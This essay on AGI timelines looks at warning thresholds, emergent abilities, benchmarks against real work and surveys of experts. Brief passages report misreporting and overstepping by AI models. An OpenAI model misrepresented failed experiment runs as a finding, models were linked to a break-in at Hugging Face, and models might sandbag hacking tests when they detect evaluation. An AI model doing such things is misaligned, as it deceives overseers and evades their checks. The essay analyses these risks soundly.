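With *w* = 0.2, warnings begin when a model has about 63% of the effective compute at the threshold. If *s* = 0.5, each model has about three times the effective compute of the last, and the chance of a warning is 40%. Doubling *s* to 1.0, so that each model has ten times as much as the last, lowers the chance to 20%.

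| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| *w* = 0.2 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| *w* = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

These are the chances that a warning appears. If people take such a warning seriously only half the time, the 40% becomes 20%.

Speed affects the result by changing *s*. A company that tests a new model every six months, while effective compute grows tenfold a year, takes steps of 0.5. If growth rises to a hundredfold a year and the schedule stays the same, the steps become 1.0 and the chance of a warning falls from 40% to 20%. The company can restore the 40% by testing every three months, including on partly trained models. It would still have less time to react, because progress from the earliest possible warning to the threshold takes about ten weeks at tenfold growth and five at a hundredfold.

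Ignorance of the mechanism matters in two other ways. Developers who knew where the threshold was could stop short of it however fast they were going. With a theory, they would also know what to look for, which would make *w* larger. Fermi's counters gave useful readings long before the pile was finished, so he could add whole layers at a time until he was near the end. Without a theory, slowing down helps only if *w* is greater than zero, because otherwise no warning comes at any speed.

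Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021, doubts that AI will advance in large steps. He argues that valuable technology usually takes a great deal of work, and that the more it is worth, the more people are already working on it. A large industry therefore rarely overlooks a small idea with very large effects. The Wright Flyer was of little practical use, and aircraft became important only after years of investment. He expects AI that is mediocre at research to come well before AI that is brilliant at it, and he expects people to notice its effects. In the model, that means a small *s* and a large *w*. Christiano does not rule out a jump, and he has put the probability at about 30% that the world economy will double in one year without first having doubled over four years.

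Yudkowsky replied that research teams often stop benefiting from extra people at around fifty, and that some breakthroughs have no weaker predecessors that do much of the same job. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* adds that engines and chess programs improved steadily for decades but suddenly became able to replace horses or beat the best players. Experiments are needed to tell whether AI abilities emerge in the same way. In AI research, events so far support Christiano's view, because AI was already doing a large share of the work before anyone had built a SAR, and more than a thousand insiders took that as a warning.

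### Agreeing on an alarm in advance

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If developers agreed beforehand on how to respond to some milestone, even a fairly arbitrary one, it might work as an alarm. OpenAI had tried something similar in its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy that defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

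The break-in at Hugging Face tested that promise. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported this, but saw room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the models used covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

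OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, concerned a different model, Astra. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned run of that kind while it trained and tested on a smaller scale, which corresponds to taking smaller steps in the model above. People still argued about whether a model had crossed the threshold, even though OpenAI had written it down and experts know how to test the skill it covers. OpenAI acted on the preliminary evidence before that argument was settled.

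The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show AGI was getting close. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that canaries help only if they appear well before AGI does. At the speeds in the example above, a warning at *w* = 0.2 would leave weeks.

### An argument without a date

An unknown threshold may also be a long way off. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. That is true, but it does not show that the threshold is close either. The ratio *w*/*s* gives the chance of a warning whenever the crossing comes, but does not indicate when that will be.

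The immediate risk depends heavily on how far away the threshold is. Suppose today's best model shows no warning signs, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next five powers of ten. With *s* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.2, the next model crosses the threshold without warning if it lies between 0.2 and 0.5 powers of ten above today's model. The chance of that is about 6%. If the range is twenty powers of ten instead, the chance is 1.5%.

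A related objection is that someone could have made the same argument in 1970, when nothing dangerous was near. Yudkowsky accepts that people were already saying "fifty years" sixty years before he wrote. He answers with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that people would start preparing at once if astronomers saw an alien fleet thirty years away. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who means to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can think of at the time.

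Another of his readers compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the average wait is twenty more rolls. This is correct, and a person who would be ruined by a one should take the 5% chance on the next roll seriously. But a constant 5% chance would justify the same precautions in any year, and Yudkowsky's answer works best for precautions that require little sacrifice. Stopping AI development would require a great deal, so to justify it people need evidence about timelines that shows the odds are worse now than they were in 1970.

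People who accept most of the argument still disagree about how much to rely on getting a warning. Scott Alexander's *Book review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes moderates who would wait until truly dangerous AI is closer, when they expect to understand the threat better and have more public support. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, does not expect a clear enough warning and wants to ban research on AI capabilities immediately.

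A warning must also lead people to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no such event will produce an adequate response. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks, and in September other major developers backed an essay by Amodei that called for slower development. But White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still struggling to agree on what to do.

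## Whether a crossing would be sudden, and whether it would be noticed

The threshold argument assumes that a dangerous ability could arrive with little warning, and that people could explain away the warning they got. Researchers have looked for sudden jumps in language models and in the history of other technologies. Whether anyone would notice a jump depends on how well tests measure what a model can do. The models of late 2026 excel at some tests and fail others.

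### Abilities that appear abruptly

The average performance of language models improves fairly steadily with size, but some abilities do not. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict it. The typical test gives a model a few worked examples and then a new problem of the same kind. Models do no better than random guessing up to a certain size, and far better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among the abilities that seemed to appear in this way.

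A developer who tested every new model for the ability to plan a cyberattack might record five failures and then a success, and nothing about the fifth failure would show that the next model would succeed.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result. A model with an 80% chance of getting each step right completes the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time.

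| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

If success on single steps rose gently with model size, success on whole tasks would stay near zero and then rise sharply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted earlier results using continuous scores, which give credit for near misses, and found mostly smooth curves. They called emergence a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes this to mean that emergence was an illusion if people call an ability emergent because they could not predict it, and a different score would have let them predict it.

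The jump in finished tasks still matters to anyone affected by them. A model that completes a ten-step cyberattack 60% of the time is far more dangerous than one that completes it 11% of the time, even if its accuracy on each step improved smoothly. Measuring single steps, as the scoring objection suggests, would give a developer earlier warning, because the scores would show 80%, then 85%, then 90%. But the developer has to know what the steps are. Single-step scores can also mislead on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish a fifty-step task. It becomes likely to finish only somewhere between 95% and 99%, when its single-step scores look almost perfect and further gains look trivial.

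### Jumps that survive better scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo allowed that some jumps might be genuine, and later experiments suggest that some are. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models saved partway through training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It marked the answers right or wrong, then replaced those marks with two continuous scores. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, one that gives the right option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12, and one that is certain of the right answer scores zero.

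All three measures began to improve markedly only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. If scoring had created the jump, the continuous scores should have improved gradually throughout. Du and colleagues concluded that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

Their result gives developers some help. Training loss falls fairly predictably with more computing power, so a developer who knows the loss at which exam skill appears can estimate which future model will reach it. But nobody can identify that loss for an ability until a model has shown the ability, so the result doesn't help predict when entirely new abilities will appear.

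One artificial task has a threshold that is known in advance. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, pass information through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) finds that a puzzle called the retrieval problem requires a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty. A network with fewer layers cannot solve the puzzle at that level, and no change in scoring will make it look as if it can. Fermi's team had this sort of knowledge about their pile, but nobody has a similar result for planning a cyberattack or running a research project.

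By 2025, researchers had not settled on an explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* followed Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's advice to look inside models with continuous measures, and still found abrupt changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that finer scoring smooths out some jumps but not others, and that particular abilities remain difficult to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Developers can therefore forecast a model's overall error quite well, and a known skill reasonably well if they have a fine enough measure of it, but they are much worse at forecasting an ability that nobody has thought to break into steps. These experiments are also more informative about learning to predict text than about later training on problems with checkable answers, which has produced many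 recent gains.

### Jumps in other technologies

Technologies rarely leap far ahead of their past progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. In 2007, for instance, the best chess programs gained a little over five years' worth of progress in one step. In an investigation it described as incomplete, AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones.

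AI Impacts gives five examples of large jumps but does not say how many technologies it checked or how it picked its cases, so the examples cannot show how often jumps occur. Five jumps would be one in ten if it had checked 50 technologies, and one in a thousand if it had checked 5,000. Starting with famous breakthroughs would make jumps look too common, while missing obscure measures would make them look too rare. Identifying a jump also takes judgement about what earlier progress would have led to. The examples show that large jumps happen, but AI Impacts' statement that they are rare is an informed impression.

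AI Impacts also leaves out measures that start from zero, since the first item of any kind is infinitely many years ahead of none. It argues that this doesn't exclude the case people worry about, the first AI that can do some dangerous thing, because an important new ability would also cause a jump in something broader that people were already measuring. For example, an AI with a trait that could revolutionise the economy should suddenly raise the profit a company can make from given resources.

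Several arguments hold that AGI will be an exception to the low rate of jumps, and AI Impacts found none of them convincing:

- **Human evolution.** People are far more successful than other apes despite being close relatives, so a small improvement in a mind might have huge effects. But evolution did not select apes for physics or engineering. If it had, there might have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were only somewhat worse at them than people are. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets people share discoveries, than to individual intelligence.
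- **One simple idea.** Intelligence might depend on a single insight, and whoever finds it would leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are rare anyway.
- **Copying.** A company that has built one AGI can quickly run a great many copies. The same is true of a new audio player, which causes no upheaval because every copy replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can make an existing jump more important, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.
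- **Uneven skills.** By the time a machine can match people at everything, it will be far better than people at some things. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be superb at spotting cyclists. AI Impacts answers that people seldom hand over a whole job at once, so the machine's strengths come into use earlier.
- **Feedback.** AI that improves AI could make each advance come faster than the last. Strictly, this is fast growth and not a jump, though it might look like one to anybody living through it. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, but says that a quantitative model predicting very fast growth could change its mind.

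Events have since supported AI Impacts' reply about uneven skills. In 2026, AI was settling famous problems in mathematics while still miscounting objects in photographs, so its superhuman skills have arrived one at a time, well before it could match people at everything.

The history of technology is better evidence against a leap from weak AI to superhuman AI than against a missed warning. In the last section's example, a company that tested a new system every six months had a 60% chance of getting no warning, even though each system was only half a year's progress ahead of the one before. AI Impacts would not count such a step as a jump, and the jumps it classes as large are at least twenty times that size. A company could therefore pass a threshold between two tests even if progress followed its trend exactly.

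### High scores and failed work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in 2026, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. It also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of tests that François Chollet started as collections of unfamiliar puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers. Someone judging by these scores could easily conclude that the model had reached AGI.

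Epoch AI gave the same model some of its own work. The October round covered six models and 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with an average of 65%, meaning they met about two thirds of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A manager would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

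In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgement. They also warn against using the score to judge how far models still have to go, because the 65% may be the easy part. For example, a model can suggest promising research directions but fail to turn them into an experiment that anyone could run.

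They offer three reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. Designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train models specifically for the test.

Tests that imitate real jobs avoid some of this but have their own problems. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks for one such test, APEX-Agents, and supplied folders full of files, many of them irrelevant. The designers also used language models to help make the tasks harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that nobody knows how far this moved the tasks from these professionals' actual work, so a low score could reflect unusually difficult tasks.

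The figure was even lower for real freelance jobs a year earlier. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a study by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in which 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's work. The best system, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of its jobs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met it on 0.8%.

Epoch repeated its exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the index rates them about equal. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On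 research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for developers who hope to use one AI to judge whether another has passed a threshold.

These are a few tasks at one research organisation, and a hospital or a building firm might get different results. They are also the kind of tasks that matter if the threshold is set at the ability to do AI research, since they involve choosing a question, designing an experiment and interpreting the result.

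A model can fail every task and still be improving quickly. The leading score rose from 65% to about 82% between the October and November rounds, although Epoch may have changed the tasks or the marking in between. Work that meets 82% of the standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so the employer may save little. Once a model reliably meets the whole standard, the employer can stop checking. Epoch has already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own daily work. If many tasks are at 80% or 90%, a modest further improvement could bring many of them up to the full standard within months. To a manager this would feel like a jump, for the same reason that success at a ten-step task rises sharply when each step gets a little more reliable.

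### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

A second result from November 2026 concerns questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked models, for example, to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available that spring got it wrong in four attempts and at least three of four people got it right. They also wrote three close variants of each question, changing the names, layout or order of clauses, which made 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. Eighteen models then answered every question six times without tools.

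The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. For each version, the researchers took the model's six attempts and calculated the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. With no mistakes, the chance is 100%. With one mistake, it is a third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the mistake. With two mistakes, it is one in fifteen. They then multiplied the results for the four versions to get the score for the family.

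Small differences on a single try therefore become large over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on sixteen answers. Someone who asks each question once would hardly notice the difference, but it could decide whether a company lets a model run unattended.

The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the final set of original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved on a single try. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how many would have been right sixteen times in a row. Kelly and colleagues also made the exam hard for AI by discarding questions that their first models always got right, so scores were lower than they would have been on a random selection of easy questions.

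About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the opposite. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between people's and models' performance was −0.64, on a scale where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Anyone who judges a model by what a person with the same strengths could do will overestimate it on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

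A single failure is also a poor guide to what a model can do. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it mostly failed on just one of the four versions and got the other three right every time. If the model had lacked the skill, it should usually have failed the other versions too.

Humanity's First Exam and Epoch's real-work study put the two leading models in opposite orders.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
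|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, one answer | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's First Exam, sixteen answers | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| Epoch's own work, average share of the standard met | 65% | about 82% |
| Epoch tasks on which the model met the full standard | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 models in the exam and Fable 5.2 came ninth, but Fable 5.2 was well ahead at the work of a research organisation. Reading a neon sign correctly sixteen times and planning a good experiment are evidently separate abilities. A developer could not have told from any single score which model was closer to being able to do research by itself.

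### Abilities that tests miss

For someone who fears an unnoticed crossing, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it hides an ability the model already has. Testers can produce such a score by giving a model too little time. Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer, and the tester can choose how much to allow. When Kelly and colleagues turned this reasoning off for Gemini 3.6 Flash, it scored 8.0% for sixteen correct answers, compared with 44.7% at a high setting. On mathematics and symbol manipulation, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% at a low setting and 97.5% at a high one. The model was the same in each comparison, so a tester who used only the lower setting would have missed a good deal of what it could do.

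A model's score also depends on whether it can use tools and how its refusals are counted. The exam did not allow programming tools, although a model that can run a short program can easily sort a list or count the letters in a sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and Kelly and colleagues counted those as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Treating refusals as failures is reasonable for harmless questions, but it would be a serious mistake in a test of whether a model can design a weapon, because someone might later find a way around the refusal.

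Test results also depend heavily on how the tester words the request. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), by Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, describes a typical case. Mollick asked the model to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. After more feedback, the model produced a site covering 35 major works, with annotations drawn from Auden's writing. Mollick thought the site would have taken people months to make. The model made each correction in minutes, but Mollick had to point out the problems, and could not always tell whether they came from the model, the instructions or a difference of taste. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a much weaker result.

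A model might also detect that it is being tested. If it has learned in training that developers restrict models that are good at hacking, it might deliberately do badly on a hacking test and score zero, the same as a model with no knowledge of hacking.

Testers can allow more time, supply tools and try different instructions, but they can't try everything. So although a success proves that a model has an ability, failure doesn't rule it out. In the model of warnings, weak testing shortens the distance over which anyone sees the signs. If testers miss the signs for the first half of that distance, the company in the earlier example has a 20% chance of a warning instead of 40%.

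### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think the crossing has already happened. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in Nature arguing that the best AI of the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that the matter is debatable. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The strongest evidence for the claim is how many different things one model can do. Mollick defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer, and gave Fable 5.2 work from several fields. It turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console with six games on the first try, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments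 were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of business students had handed it in at the end of a semester.

Someone who thinks AGI is here can add that sceptics expect a consistency from AI that they would never expect from a person. A brilliant lawyer may be unable to read a scientific chart, and people wrongly answered about one in eleven of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

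Mollick says only "almost". The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most complete jobs, and even within it Fable 5.2 has gaps that are hard to predict. Mollick ended the business experiment before the model could take anyone's money, partly because he doubted it would deliver what it had promised. A few hours of human work a week might have been enough for a real attempt, but then a person would still have been running the company.

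The argument that AGI has not arrived rests on this need for supervision. An employee who produces two thirds or four fifths of an acceptable report, and cannot tell which part is missing, leaves the hard part of the job to someone else. Epoch counts a task as automated only when nobody has to repair the result, and no model met that standard on any of the November tasks. Current AI also falls far short of TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

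Much of the disagreement is about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article gave the example of GPT-5, which scored 57% on a test of ten cognitive abilities. A version of the score that penalises unevenness cuts this to roughly 24%. A system that scored 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, long-term memory, would average 90% but be useless in any job that requires remembering what happened last week. Both descriptions of the system would be accurate, so further experiments won't settle which one should determine whether it counts as AGI.

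Some researchers have tried to avoid drawing a line. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, and researchers at Google DeepMind have published a scale of levels. The essay predicts no clear moment of arrival, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. A company's announcement would not be reliable evidence either. According to the essay, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early. Any company also has a reason to wait, because an announcement would bring scrutiny.

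Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud plainly, which helps them plan, since they know to bring a rope for the stretch with poor visibility. As they climb, a faint haze thickens around them, and no single step takes them from outside the cloud to inside it.

The dispute over AGI only weakly supports the fear that AGI might arrive unnoticed. Many people are examining the released models closely, and there does not seem to be a sharp threshold for them to miss. They disagree mainly because they mean different things by "AGI".

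A particular ability could still have a threshold. *agi (disambiguation)* draws a comparison with climate change, where talk of a single tipping point is misleading because there are several regional ones, and scientists cannot predict exactly where they lie. The essay uses this to argue for paying attention to gradual harms. But regional tipping points are real thresholds, and an ice sheet could pass one while people were still arguing about the global average. The ability to do AI research without human help, or to break into well-defended computers, may have a similar threshold. For AI research, the Epoch results are fairly reassuring about the models available to the public in November 2026, because a system that mistakes its own badly chosen settings for a discovery is not ready to replace a researcher who would catch the error. The results do not show what unreleased models can do,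 and only a company's own staff and the testers it invites can examine those.

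## What surveys and forecasting panels say

For more than a decade, pollsters have asked researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect AGI. Changing the wording of the question can shift the answer by decades, so a date from a poll is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what was asked.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in their looser sense, which required machines to match an ordinary person at most jobs. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050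 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. For a 50% chance, people from the AGI conferences gave 2040, while the most cited authors gave 2050.

Katja Grace led a larger series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added four more venues. The survey uses the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task.

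| Round | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT was launched. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the larger sample does not explain the change.

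Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Both rounds included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of success moved one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Most of these dates were less than ten years away, so they had little room to move earlier. But 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had also forecast in 2016 now had later dates, even though the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI in general more than about most of the tasks it would have to do.

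About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not reply. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across the groups they could identify and found that most were similar. This makes bias from differences such as where people work less likely, but they could not test whether expecting AGI soon affected who replied, because the views of those who didn't reply are unknown.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress might become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the probability of a dramatic speed-up was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

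Other large surveys have measured researchers' attitudes without asking for a date. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to find out whether the loudest voices in the public debate represented the field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes the survey as probably the largest of its kind. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% of respondents agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The statement gave no date, so those who agreed could have expected AGI in 2030 or in 2300.

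In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy rather than timing, since a researcher could hold it because AGI seems close or because even a small chance of disaster seems too high.

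### Asking for a year or for a probability

In each round of its survey, AI Impacts split respondents at random. Half received three probabilities and gave a number of years for each, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had done. The other half received three numbers of years and gave a probability for each. The median answers about HLMI in the 2023 round were as follows.

| People asked for a year | People asked for a probability |
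|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Respondents who had to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those who had to give a probability for the same period said 30%. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and put the 50% point at 2040 for the first group (17 years away) and 2057 for the second (34 years away). The published date of 2047 combines the two.

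The groups were chosen at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference. It has had the same effect in every round. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Müller and Bostrom used only the version that produces earlier dates, so their poll might have given a noticeably later date if they had used both.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

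Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect on the forecasts. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should not come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because occupations consist of tasks, yet researchers put it 75 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

AI Impacts asked different researchers about tasks and occupations, so few of them were contradicting themselves. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

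Both groups were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. That should have ruled out priests, whom 80,000 Hours mentions in its explanation of the gap, but respondents may have skimmed the instructions.

Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse, but they would have to be unusually pessimistic for this to add 69 years.

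The other difference is that respondents had to think about jobs that would be hard to automate before they gave a date for FAOL, but not before they gave one for HLMI. They first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56). A respondent might have spent several minutes imagining how hard it would be to automate the work of a surgeon or a mathematician, and would then naturally have chosen a date for FAOL later than the dates for all of these jobs.

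In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more possible explanations, based on their testing of the questions. Some people might have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others might have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instructions. The published paper says the cause is unknown. AI Impacts could test the effect of hard cases by asking some respondents about the same occupations before asking them about HLMI.

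A third approach gave a date close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If someone joined five years ago and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance, the remaining four fifths will take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But each projection covered only one area, and AI that can do everything won't exist until the slowest area reaches human level. The method also assumed constant speed, although 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it.

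Academic articles that give a date from the 2023 survey tend to give only the earlier one, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and omit the later one, for full automation of labour (FAOL). Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey results for AI Impacts, looked at 20 academic articles that cited them. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

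### Combining thousands of answers

A published date such as 2047 also depends on how the analysts process the answers. Each respondent supplies only three points, for example a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The analysts fit a curve to those points to estimate the person's probability for all other years, then merge all the curves into one.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This type of curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the points but usually not the third. One respondent saw a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the overall result barely changed.

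The method of merging the curves makes a much larger difference. Averaging the years does not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Grace and colleagues instead averaged everyone's probability for each year, while Adamczewski took the median, which gives a few unusual answers less weight.

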